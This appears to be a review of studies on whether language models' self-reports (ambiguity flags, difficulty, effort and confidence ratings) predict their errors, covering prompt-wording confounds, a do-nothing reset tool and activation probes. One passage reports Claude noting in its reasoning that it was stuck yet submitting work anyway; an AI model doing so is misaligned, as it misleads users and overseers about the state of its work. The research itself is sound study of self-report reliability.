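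For *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote four altered versions of each of 164 short Python tasks, and of many more from a second, harder collection. One task asks for the strings in a list that contain a given substring. One altered version says "pattern" instead of "substring", which could mean literal text or a regular expression (a formula that matches many strings).

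The planted ambiguity is not always convincing, even though experts checked every altered version of the 164 tasks. One task originally asked for the product of a number's odd digits, and the altered version asks for "the product of the digits". For 3526, the original task's answer is 15, but most people reading the altered version would multiply all four digits and get 180. A model could reasonably call this request clear, so some failures to flag ambiguity are not real mistakes.

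### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

A model's hit rate is the share of ambiguous requests that it flags as ambiguous, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clear requests that it flags as ambiguous.

Suppose researchers give two models 100 ambiguous requests and the 100 clear originals. The first model flags all 200 as ambiguous. The second flags 70 of the ambiguous requests and 20 of the clear ones. The first model has the higher hit rate (100% versus 70%), but its false-alarm rate is also 100%, so its flags don't help distinguish ambiguous requests from clear ones. Of the 90 requests the second model flags, 70 (78%) are ambiguous.

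Yang and colleagues asked five models whether each request was ambiguous. They report hit rates and precision, the share of flagged requests that really are ambiguous. Because each set of altered requests has the same number of originals, the false-alarm rate follows from these two figures:

false-alarm rate = hit rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The table gives the results for the 164 tasks, with hit rates averaged over the four kinds of ambiguity.

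| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 87% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 64% |
| CodeLlama | 32% | 29% |

Claude 3.5 comes close to flagging every request as ambiguous. On the harder tasks, GPT-4 flagged clear requests slightly more often than ambiguous ones (88% against 83%). These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the question itself may have led them to answer yes. *Trick or Neat* (2025) also found that some models have a "yes bias" when asked whether a sentence is ambiguous.

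Asking a model to locate the ambiguity is a stricter test. On the harder tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the requests with ambiguous grammar, but it identified the ambiguous wording or offered plausible readings for only 25% of them.

### Flagging when asked and when answering

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared what models say about a question with how they answer it. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 575 ambiguous trivia questions and 425 clear ones. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but several also flagged more than half of the clear ones. GPT-4 flagged only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous questions and about 10% of the clear ones.

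When told to answer directly, the models almost never asked for clarification. The highest rate was about 5%, for Claude models on ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models know about the ambiguity but don't show it. "Know" is too strong for a model that also flags most clear questions as ambiguous, and the instruction to answer directly partly explains why the models rarely asked. Still, the experiment shows that a model that doesn't mention ambiguity in its answer may well report it when asked.

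Coding agents have more opportunity to ask questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real software problems and had GPT-4o write a summary of each that left out most of the detail. Each agent received either the full description or the summary, and could ask a simulated user questions. Neutral instructions said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, moderate ones told it to check that it had all the necessary information, and strong ones said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often agents asked a question within their first three turns, first when given the summary (the hit rate) and then when given the full description (the false-alarm rate).

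| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Llama's rate of clarifying questions roughly doubled when the instructions encouraged them, but the model was no better at distinguishing summaries from full descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4 improved under the strong instructions, with more hits and fewer false alarms. DeepSeek's rate of questions fell as the instructions encouraged them more, and Qwen's was always zero.

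The summaries were also shorter and vaguer than the full descriptions, with fewer error messages and code snippets. An agent could therefore do well by asking whenever a description looked short or vague, without working out what was missing. Most agents did badly even though this shortcut was available.

### Whether flagged requests are the ones that go wrong

Ambiguity lowers accuracy. Su and Cardie's models answered 46% of the ambiguous questions correctly on average, compared with 54% of the clear ones. But this doesn't show that models fail on the particular requests they flag as ambiguous, and none of these three studies appears to check whether they do.

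Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that the link between GPT-4's flags and its errors would be weak. GPT-4's programs passed the tests 73% of the time on the clear requests and about 65% of the time on the altered ones. It flagged 64% of the clear requests and 75% of the altered ones. If its flags were related to its errors only through whether a request had been altered, it would be right on about 68% of the requests it flagged and 69% of those it didn't. The real gap could be larger if GPT-4 also tends to flag difficult requests, but then the flags would be acting as reports of difficulty.

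The tests also count some answers that fit an ambiguous request as errors, because they accept only the reading that the original author intended. A program that multiplies all the digits fails, although it follows the altered request exactly. An experimenter would need to separate answers that are wrong under every reading from answers that fit a reading the user didn't mean.

Trinh and colleagues' study avoids some of these problems. Each of its 300 coding and database tasks has three to five gaps, where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. They selected tasks that models almost never pass without asking questions, so a model that overlooks a gap nearly always fails. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 asked about only 23%. For both models, 54% of the questions were relevant. Claude solved 91% of these tasks within three attempts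 when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing.

Every task contains gaps, so the experiment cannot measure a false-alarm rate for clear requests. The closest substitute is the share of irrelevant questions. Most of the gaps appear only after the agent starts work. When Claude had no access to the database, it asked about 11% of them.

A model can notice a problem without asking about it. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classify as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Counting only Claude's questions would miss these reports.

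Newer models are better at this kind of work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models question a simulated client about 100 incomplete software requests based on real freelance jobs. It tested each model's understanding of the requirements separately from its finished software. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on understanding and delivered working software for 67% of the jobs. The two scores were closely correlated across the nine models (r = 0.89), though stronger models would probably do better at both anyway. Every request was incomplete and the instructions required the models to ask questions, so the experiment can't show whether they recognize when they don't need to ask.

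### Checking a report against many answers

Researchers can also look for ambiguity in a model's behavior by asking it the same question many times, in separate conversations, and grouping the answers by meaning. If six out of ten answers are Scarlett Johansson and four are Sterling Holloway, the answers are split between the two films. A single answer would not show this split, because models often commit to one reading without mentioning the others (Saparina and Lapata, 2025, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*). Researchers can then ask the model whether the question is ambiguous and compare its reply with the split.

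Yang and colleagues collected five programs per request and measured the share of program pairs that gave different results on at least one test. This share rose from 14% on the clear requests to 28% on the altered ones for GPT-4, and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3.

These figures also show that models often report ambiguity when their answers agree. If one of five programs behaves differently from the rest, four of the ten possible pairs conflict, so any disagreement means that at least 40% of pairs conflict. On the clear requests, an average of 16.8% of Claude 3.5's pairs conflicted, so its programs can have disagreed on at most 42% of those requests. Claude flagged 94% of them as ambiguous, so on at least half of the clear requests it reported an ambiguity that had no visible effect on its programs.

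Models can also report no ambiguity when their programs conflict. On the altered requests, an average of 39% of CodeLlama's pairs of programs conflicted, so at least 39% of the requests had programs that conflicted. CodeLlama flagged only 32% of the requests, so for at least 7% its programs conflicted but it reported no ambiguity. But CodeLlama is a weak model, and many of its programs probably differ because they contain different mistakes. On the harder tasks, about half of its pairs conflicted even when the request was clear.

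A split in a model's answers therefore doesn't prove that the question is ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) points out that answers can also vary because the model doesn't know the answer, or because several compatible answers are acceptable. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two incompatible answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta, because "Georgia" can mean the country or the US state. A model that is guessing a date may give just as many different answers to a clear question. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) also uses answers to slightly reworded versions of the question, chosen to preserve the ambiguity. This may reveal variation that repeating the same wording misses, but a model that is guessing could also change its answer when the question is reworded.

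Tang and colleagues use a more direct check. For each answer a model proposes, they have it write a clarified question that should lead to that answer, such as one that names the 1967 film. They then ask the model that question several times. If it reliably gives the same answer, the answer probably reflects a distinct reading of the original question. But a model can also repeat a false answer every time.

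A model that knows only the 2016 film will always name Johansson, so its answers won't split even though the question is ambiguous. Tang and colleagues use "model ambiguity" for the readings that a model can answer, as opposed to all the readings that the question allows. Answers can also fail to split when a model knows both films but always picks the more recent one. That model would be right to report ambiguity, but its sampled answers would wrongly suggest that the report was mistaken.

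Asking a strong model to list the possible answers to a question can reveal readings that its ordinary answers don't. Tang and colleagues compared this method with repeated sampling on a carefully checked set of 100 questions, scoring from 0 to 100 how well each method recovered the valid answers that a model could give. For GPT-5.5, a single request to list all plausible answers scored 68, compared with 62 for 50 separate samples. For a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the list scored 23 and the samples 33.

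### Changing how readily a model reports ambiguity

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use signal detection theory to separate how well a model discriminates from how readily it responds. Applied to flags, the two measures are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the model flags ambiguous and clear requests at the same rate. The model tends not to flag requests when c is positive, and tends to flag them when c is negative.

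In the coding-agent experiment, Llama's c fell from 0.14 to −1.52 when the instructions changed from neutral to strong, while its d′ stayed near zero (−0.08 and 0.08). With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4's d′ rose from 1.56 to 2.80 and its c changed little. Someone who looked only at hit rates would see a large improvement in both models.

Training can also change only a model's criterion for reporting missing information. Dong and colleagues shifted the activations of four open models so that they said yes more often when asked whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They then trained an unshifted copy of each model to imitate the shifted one. Afterwards, all four copies were also more likely to say that a reasoning problem contained enough information to solve, although their training had not included that question. Their ability to distinguish complete problems from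 incomplete ones barely changed (AUROC moved by at most 0.02). Accuracy on these problems rose by 4.1 percentage points for one Qwen model, which had been too reluctant to say yes, and fell by 1.1 points for another.

Training a model to be helpful could have a similar effect. Su and Cardie suggest that when human raters prefer direct answers, models learn not to mention ambiguity even if they can recognize it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with different rewards. Rewarding every clarifying question would create the opposite problem, since a model could get the reward by always asking one.

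Even the number of questions a model asks can be a misleading sign of how well it detects ambiguity. In the shopping dialogues of *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), one method mostly offered to help with something else or to add an item to the cart, and asked only a handful of questions about which object the user meant. It was no more accurate than a method that never asked. Another method learned to ask in all of the ambiguous dialogues and none of the clear ones by continuing to ask while more than one object fit. This simple rule worked because every ambiguity in the task was of the same kind.

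Training can improve discrimination on more varied tasks if the reward depends on what the model asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap in the request, taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and adding a reward for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, the model found more of the gaps, and a larger share of its questions were relevant. A model that had only become more willing to ask would have found more gaps but also asked more irrelevant questions. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks of each type.

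## Separating a report from the prompt's wording and the look of the task

Suppose a user calls a long spreadsheet problem "overwhelming", and the model rates it 8 out of 10 for difficulty and then gets it wrong. The rating predicted the error, but it may have come from the user's word, the length of the spreadsheet or the model's own processing. To tell these sources apart, researchers have to vary the wording, the look of the task and the real load independently.

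### Talk of load without load

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher prepares four versions of the same 100 problems. The real load is either low or high (for example, the lines are in order or shuffled), and the prompt either doesn't mention load or warns that the task is confusing and demanding. A model solves every version and rates its difficulty from 1 to 10.

| | No talk of load | Talk of load |
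|---|---|---|
| Low load | rating 3, errors 10% | rating 6, errors 10% |
| High load | rating 3.5, errors 40% | rating 6.5, errors 40% |

These ratings mostly follow the prompt's wording. The warning raises the rating by three points without changing the errors, while the higher load raises it by only half a point even though the errors quadruple.

If the warning had made the model give up more often, a higher rating would have been correct. The warning also makes the prompt longer, so the other versions should contain a neutral sentence of the same length.

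This kind of echo is hard to detect in ordinary prompts because people usually call hard tasks hard. A programmer asks for help with "a really nasty bug", and a textbook marks its hardest exercises as challenging. So a model mostly sees low load without the warning and high load with it. In the example, ratings rise from 3 to 6.5 between these two conditions, while errors rise from 10% to 40%. The AUROC is a respectable 0.70, although six-sevenths of the rise in ratings comes from the warning.

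If only the easy problems carried the warning, the model would rate them 6 and the hard ones 3.5, and the AUROC would fall to 0.30, which is worse than guessing. With all four versions in equal numbers, the AUROC is 0.60. The model behaves the same way in each case, and the AUROC changes only because different problems carry the warning.

Ratings that strongly echo the prompt can still contain other information. Among the prompts without the warning, the AUROC is still 0.70, because the high-load problems always get the extra half point. Real ratings vary from problem to problem, so a half-point difference would be much less useful.

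Before a model has tried a problem, it can justifiably rely on the prompt's wording, because a user's warning is reasonable evidence that the problem is hard. It is more worrying if the warning still outweighs everything else after the model has finished its attempt.

### A reset tool that does nothing

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) used half of this design, changing the wording but keeping the task the same. Four models from 2025 tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, giving a new reason each time. With each action, each model had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). The task was impossible, so real progress could not affect the ratings.

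In some runs, the models also had a reset tool. Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain" and said it would restore the system to a neutral state, but the tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control runs, the extra tool reported that the system was working normally. The table shows how the strain ratings changed between the use of each tool and the model's next action.

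| Model | After the reset tool | After the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Ratings fell by 1.17 points overall after the reset tool was used. GPT-5.1's ratings averaged only about 2 when it used the tool, so they had little room to fall.

Timing could explain part of these drops. The models chose when to use the tools, and the reset tool's description advised them to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway. The status tool doesn't fully control for this, because its description gave no such advice. But timing can't easily explain why Opus's ratings averaged 3.01 over whole sessions when it had the reset tool and 3.65 when it had the status tool, even though it used the reset tool for only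 6% of its actions.

Szeider also tested the tool's description and its message separately, and concluded that the description matters more. That doesn't hold for Gemini, whose ratings fell by about the same amount with the description alone (1.65 points) as with the message alone (1.61). The description meant to be neutral in this comparison also wasn't entirely so, since it still offered the model "a fresh start".

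In another condition, the prompt told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to ignore any language about strain. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result. Telling a model to ignore the wording therefore does not reliably remove the wording's influence.

Szeider considers two explanations for the lower ratings. The models may write what fits the story of a reset, or the description may change their processing, much as a placebo can reduce pain, in which case the lower ratings would be accurate. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which is right. The answer makes no difference for predicting errors, because the ratings fell while the task stayed impossible.

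This experiment measured strain, not difficulty or effort. Szeider suggests testing confidence in the same way, for example with the message "calibration complete". A researcher could test difficulty ratings with a tool that supposedly simplifies the problem but leaves it unchanged. No published experiment seems to have varied real load and talk of load independently to see how each affects difficulty or effort ratings.

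### Asking the question differently

The wording of the self-report question can also suggest an answer to the model. A neutral version asks how hard the task was, and a leading version asks how badly the model struggled with it. A denying version states that language models don't struggle and then asks for the same rating. Average ratings will probably differ between versions, but within each version, tasks with more real load should still get higher ratings. Asking the same leading question about every task can raise all the ratings, but it can't by itself make them track errors.

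This control is easier to run on models than on people. A researcher can save a conversation at the end of an attempt and ask each version of the question in a separate copy. Every copy contains the same attempt, and none contains the other versions of the question.

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) used a neutral prompt and a denying prompt to study how models describe their own processing. The neutral prompt told a model to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", and to invent words for what it found. The denying prompt also said the model was statistical pattern-matching with no interior life. Both prompts allowed the model to report nothing, and neither contained the words that Dadfar later counted as introspective. The denying prompt lowered the density of those words by about 1.2 standard deviations.

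Leaving the expected words out of the prompt prevents direct copying, but it doesn't remove every suggestion. Even the neutral prompt includes the words "something activates" before adding that perhaps nothing does. Giving the model permission to report nothing can also suggest that answer. Under the denying prompt, several runs ended with words such as "nothing" and "absence". Dadfar interprets these as cases where the model found nothing to report, but the output would look the same if the model were echoing the denial.

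Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether the format of the scale affects effort ratings. They replaced the numbers from 1 to 10 with ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely", and had four models answer and rate a selection of questions again. Agreement between the two formats, where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 to 0.89 for effort ratings but only 0.55 to 0.61 for self-esteem ratings. So the effort ratings are not just an artifact of the number scale, but this test didn't vary how the prompt described the task.

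Other self-reports have been less stable under such changes. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' answers to questionnaires depended on the order and labels of the options. It also cites a study in which rewording a welfare questionnaire without changing its meaning altered the answers.

Reversing the scale catches models that tend to give certain numbers whatever the task. If 10 on a 1-to-10 scale means very hard in one version and very easy in the other, a rating of 8 should become a 3. A model that writes 8 both times isn't rating the task. Comparing effort and confidence ratings is a somewhat similar check, because high effort suggests trouble and high confidence suggests success. In most of the models Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested, effort ratings fell as confidence ratings rose. The three smallest models didn't show this pattern, so they may not have been using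 the scales as intended.

The direction of the scale might also help explain why so many confidence ratings are tied at the top. Across all the models, 37.3% of confidence ratings were 10 but only 6.0% of effort ratings were 1, though each is the most favorable value on its scale. Models may tend to give high numbers. Asking how likely the answer is to be wrong, instead of right, would test this.

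A researcher can also ask the model the same question about someone else, such as the user or another AI assistant. If the model gives everyone the same rating, its rating of itself probably contains little that is specific to itself. This only works on tasks where the ratings ought to differ, since equal ratings are correct when a task is equally hard for everyone. A long translation from Finnish would be suitable, because it may be easy for the model and impossible for the user.

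### When the report and the task share a conversation

A model that gives a rating before attempting a task can read that rating while it works, so the rating can help cause the failure it predicts. A statement that the task is too long can have the same effect.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a shared conversation. Eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered questionnaires about how they intended to behave and then did tasks that matched the questionnaires. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree and answered again. In the honesty task, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice. The other tasks were a card game that measures risk-taking and a word-association test for implicit bias.

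Each questionnaire had two versions built around different policies, such as judging independently or deferring to others when uncertain. Models received the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in separate ones with the same settings and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives first). The table shows the average correlation between what a model reported and what it did.

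| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Kocielnik and colleagues identify two confounds in the shared conversation. The first is priming, in which a questionnaire that asks a model to evaluate a policy also acts as a weak instruction to follow it. The second is compliance, in which the model endorses whatever policy the questionnaire presents, so its report reflects the prompt rather than a lasting tendency.

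The sycophancy results suggest priming. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two conditions (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior was uncorrelated across conditions (−0.02). For one Qwen model, the correlation in behavior was −0.96, so its pattern of giving in to disagreement almost reversed when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation.

The link for honesty mostly held when the report and the task were in separate conversations. The link for implicit bias held completely, but it was negative. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, its associations were more stereotyped. With the tasks combined, only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations: Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 0.38 to 0.66.

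The honesty task is the closest of the four to the ratings of difficulty and confidence in other studies. Kocielnik and colleagues treat its result as provisional because the two policies in its questionnaire are not opposites, which rules out one of their checks for response style. The separate conversations also shared a system prompt, whose wording could have influenced both the report and the behavior.

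Self-reports can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When models were given characters to play, their self-reports generally agreed better between conversations but predicted behavior no better overall. For honesty, the correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Asking for a difficulty rating in a fresh conversation prevents the rating from influencing the attempt, but the model can then base its rating only on the task question. To get a report on the attempt itself, a researcher should let the model finish before showing it any self-report question.

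In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' main experiment, the models gave their ratings after their answers, but the prompt listed the rating questions together with the task, so the models had already read them when they started. The prompt also asked them to describe what they felt. The questions may have shifted the general level of the ratings or changed how the models worked. They are less likely to explain why the ratings predicted errors, because every task came with the same questions.

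### What an outsider could guess from the question

A page of dense physics looks hard however the prompt describes it. Researchers can test whether a model's rating reflects more than the task's appearance by comparing it with predictions from outsiders who see the same question.

The simplest such baseline is the length of the prompt. A text-only classifier is harder to beat. It learns from a model's past results which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, then predicts its failures on new ones. It might learn, for example, that the model is bad at chess puzzles, without any information about how the model processes them. Another model's rating of the same question reflects some understanding of what the question asks. A difficulty rating from experts or a very capable model can also take into account what a solution would involve.

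If adding the model's own rating to one of these baselines improves its predictions, the rating contains information that the baseline lacked, although a better baseline might have included it.

A model can be as good at predicting another model's correct answers as that model is itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared how well a Qwen model and a Llama model could predict which questions each of them would answer correctly. When they saw the questions without the answers, the two models predicted Qwen's results about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. If either model had private knowledge of its own abilities, it should have predicted its own results better than the other model did.

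*Masked by Consensus* (2026) explains how such comparisons could hide real self-knowledge in the model under test. Models often fail on the same questions, so an outside model can do well by predicting its own failures. A fairer comparison uses questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In math, even on these questions, classifiers using another model's activations did about as well as classifiers using the model's own. These results come from classifiers rather than self-reports, but comparisons of ratings between models need the same check.

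### Effort ratings against length and outside ratings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the effort ratings with prompt length and with outside ratings of difficulty. Effort ratings correlated only weakly with length, with a rank correlation of 0.29 on the standard questions and 0.13 on the hard ones. The outside ratings came from Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve models in the study. It rated each question's difficulty twice, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate.

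The table shows how much each of the models' own ratings added to a prediction based on the control in the first column. The figures are gains in pseudo-R², averaged over the twelve models.

| Control | Questions | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response length | Standard | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Prompt and response length | Hard | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Difficulty for a language model | Standard | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
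| Difficulty for a language model | Hard | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Difficulty for a college graduate | Standard | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Difficulty for a college graduate | Hard | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Both difficulty ratings | Standard | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Both difficulty ratings | Hard | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Effort ratings still improved the predictions significantly for all twelve models after the adjustment for length, but the outside ratings account for most of their value. On the standard questions, effort adds 0.088 to a prediction based on length but only 0.008 to one based on Opus's rating for a language model. Effort's advantage over confidence also disappears once the outside ratings are taken into account.

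Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that effort, ability and understanding largely keep their predictive value after this control. The gains are mostly still statistically significant, though on the hard questions effort was significant for only six of the twelve models after adjustment for the college-graduate rating. But the conclusion is misleading about the size of the gains, which are small. They are probably real, because with about 3,200 questions in each set, a useless rating would typically add less than 0.001.

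Effort might add even less with a better outside rating of difficulty. Opus is the only rater, and its prompt asked how difficult each question was on a scale where 10 meant very easy, which makes mistakes more likely. Averaging several raters would measure difficulty more accurately. A text-only classifier trained on each model's own results might also account for some of what effort still adds, because it could learn which topics that model is weak on.

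But the control may also remove evidence of real monitoring. If a model's processing does go worse on hard questions and its effort rating reports this correctly, the rating will agree with any good measure of difficulty, so controlling for the outside rating will remove much of the effort rating's link with errors. Opus may also have recognized how to solve many of the questions, so its ratings needn't reflect surface cues alone. The small remainder means that an outsider who never saw the model's attempt could provide most of the same information about errors, but it doesn't prove that effort ratings are guesses from the look of the task.

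### Larger models report less effort

Bhattacharyya and colleagues see preliminary signs of monitoring in the differences between models. On the same standard tasks, larger models reported less effort (a rank correlation of −0.45 with size) and more ability (0.46). Confidence also rose with size, but the correlation was weaker (0.25). On the hard tasks, the correlation for effort weakened to −0.25. If ratings depended only on the task's text, every model would give the same ratings, so these differences rule out the simplest explanation based on surface cues.

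Models could still respond to the same cues but use the rating scale differently. Larger models may have learned to describe tasks in general as easy, without using any information about a particular attempt. Size can clearly affect ratings for reasons other than competence. Self-esteem ratings changed even more with size than effort ratings did, and larger models gave lower ones (−0.54), which their greater ability doesn't easily explain. A lower average effort rating also doesn't help a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

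The twelve models also ranked the tasks by effort in a very similar order. The reported agreement on the standard tasks works out to an average rank correlation of about 0.81 between pairs of models, compared with about 0.53 for confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models may be tracking a general signal of task difficulty, or that effort ratings are more spread out than confidence ratings and therefore easier to rank. Either way, one model's effort ratings would be a good substitute for another's, at least for telling which kinds of task are hard.

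Models also reported more effort on tasks that need slow, deliberate reasoning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that surface cues alone can't explain this, because the tasks in that group look quite different from one another. But a reader can usually tell whether a question calls for calculation or a remembered fact.

A more informative comparison would use tasks that a large model solves and a small one doesn't. The difference between their effort ratings should be greatest on those tasks if the ratings reflect each model's own processing, but about the same on every task if the large model just tends to give lower numbers.

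### Changing the difficulty but not the look

Statistical controls only remove the influence of cues that researchers have measured. Another approach is to vary a task's difficulty while keeping its other features constant, as the LifeEval task in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) is meant to do. Such tasks also show how much confidence ratings change with difficulty. If confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, a model that seems well calibrated on the easy versions will be overconfident on the hard ones.

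Tasks that look harder without being harder are just as useful. One example is Gupta and colleagues' math problems with three words to remember, which were hardly any harder on average. In contrast, the red herring in *Wrong and More Confident* lowered accuracy without raising the difficulty ratings. In a study with both changes, a model that judged only by appearances would overestimate the difficulty of the problems with the memory task and underestimate the difficulty of those with the red herring.

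## Comparing reports with activity inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from the prompt, the answer and the self-report. Researchers can also download an open model, record its activations while it works, and check whether the activations contain information about difficulty or errors that the model's ratings lack. If so, better questions or further training might bring that information into the ratings. Otherwise, rewording the question won't help, because everything a model writes comes from its activations.

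### Training and testing an activation probe

An activation probe is a small program that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for difficulty, a researcher starts with a few hundred problems of known difficulty. The model reads each problem, and the researcher saves its activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. This gives a list of numbers for each problem, typically a few thousand long. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

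predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A fitting procedure finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the known difficulties. For example, with just two activations of 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 3, the predicted difficulty would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 3 = 5.5. Fitting these weights doesn't change the language model itself.

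A probe with thousands of weights can memorize a few hundred problems, so researchers need to test it on problems that weren't used to train it. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the problems into five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and report the best one, which makes the reported score slightly too high unless they also test that probe on problems they didn't use to choose it.

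### Why a readable property may not be used or reported

A high probe score shows that a simple formula can extract the property from the activations, but not that the model uses the property. Suppose the geometry problems in a collection are usually harder than the arithmetic problems. The model's activations will differ between the two topics, because the topic affects which words are likely to come next. A difficulty probe could then do well by detecting the topic, even if nothing in the model represents difficulty.

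Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by steering the model, which means adding the probe's direction to its activations as it runs. If the model's behavior changes as expected, and more than it does with a random direction of the same size, the model probably uses information along that direction. It still may not be able to report the property. Similarly, blood pressure affects the body and a doctor can read it, but most people can't say what theirs is without a measurement.

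What a probe measures also depends on the labels used to train it. If the labels record whether this particular model solved each problem, the probe estimates the model's own chances of success. This is closer to what a report of overload should reflect than an estimate of how hard people find the problem, which is what a probe trained on human difficulty ratings gives.

### Probes for difficulty

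Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained difficulty probes on 60 open models, using 500 problems from each collection of contest math, contest programming and school arithmetic. The difficulty scores were based on human performance for the contest problems and on language models' performance for school arithmetic. The best probes had a rank correlation with measured difficulty of 0.88 for contest math, 0.81 for programming and 0.58 for school arithmetic, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

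Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how difficult problems are for people better than how difficult they are for models. However, the scores based on human results are for contest problems, while those based on model results are for school arithmetic problems. The arithmetic problems probably vary less in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank whether people or models had attempted them. A fair comparison would use human and model results on the same problems. The model-based scores also describe how other models did, so neither kind of score measures whether the model under study would fail.

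For contest math, the correlation varies little between models, from 0.82 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 0.88 for a model with 70 billion. The larger model can presumably solve far more of these problems, so the two correlations should differ much more if the probes measure how well each model is doing. The probes seem mainly to detect features of the problem that even a weak model represents.

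The researchers also steered a small math model along its difficulty direction. Steering toward "easy" raised its accuracy on a standard math test, shortened its answers and made it write more code. Steering toward "hard" mostly lowered accuracy. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, but the reason may have little to do with difficulty. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, and steering toward "easy" stopped this. The researchers tested only one model and did not compare the results with steering along random directions. They also did not ask the model to rate the problems, so it is unknown whether steering would have changed its self-reports.

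### Difficulty or topic

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained probes on math problems that people had rated for difficulty, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To test how much of a probe's success other properties could explain, they adjusted the correlations for the problem's topic, the prompt's length and the entropy of the model's first output token.

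| Model | Correlation with difficulty | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

Adjusting for length, entropy and topic removes most of the original correlation, and almost all of it for Qwen. Lee and colleagues emphasize that the correlations stay positive, which suggests that the probes detect something besides these three properties. In Llama, length and entropy were only weakly related to difficulty (0.10 and 0.18), so topic probably accounts for most of the drop. The adjustment may also remove some real signal, since entropy comes from the model's own processing and could be part of how it registers difficulty.

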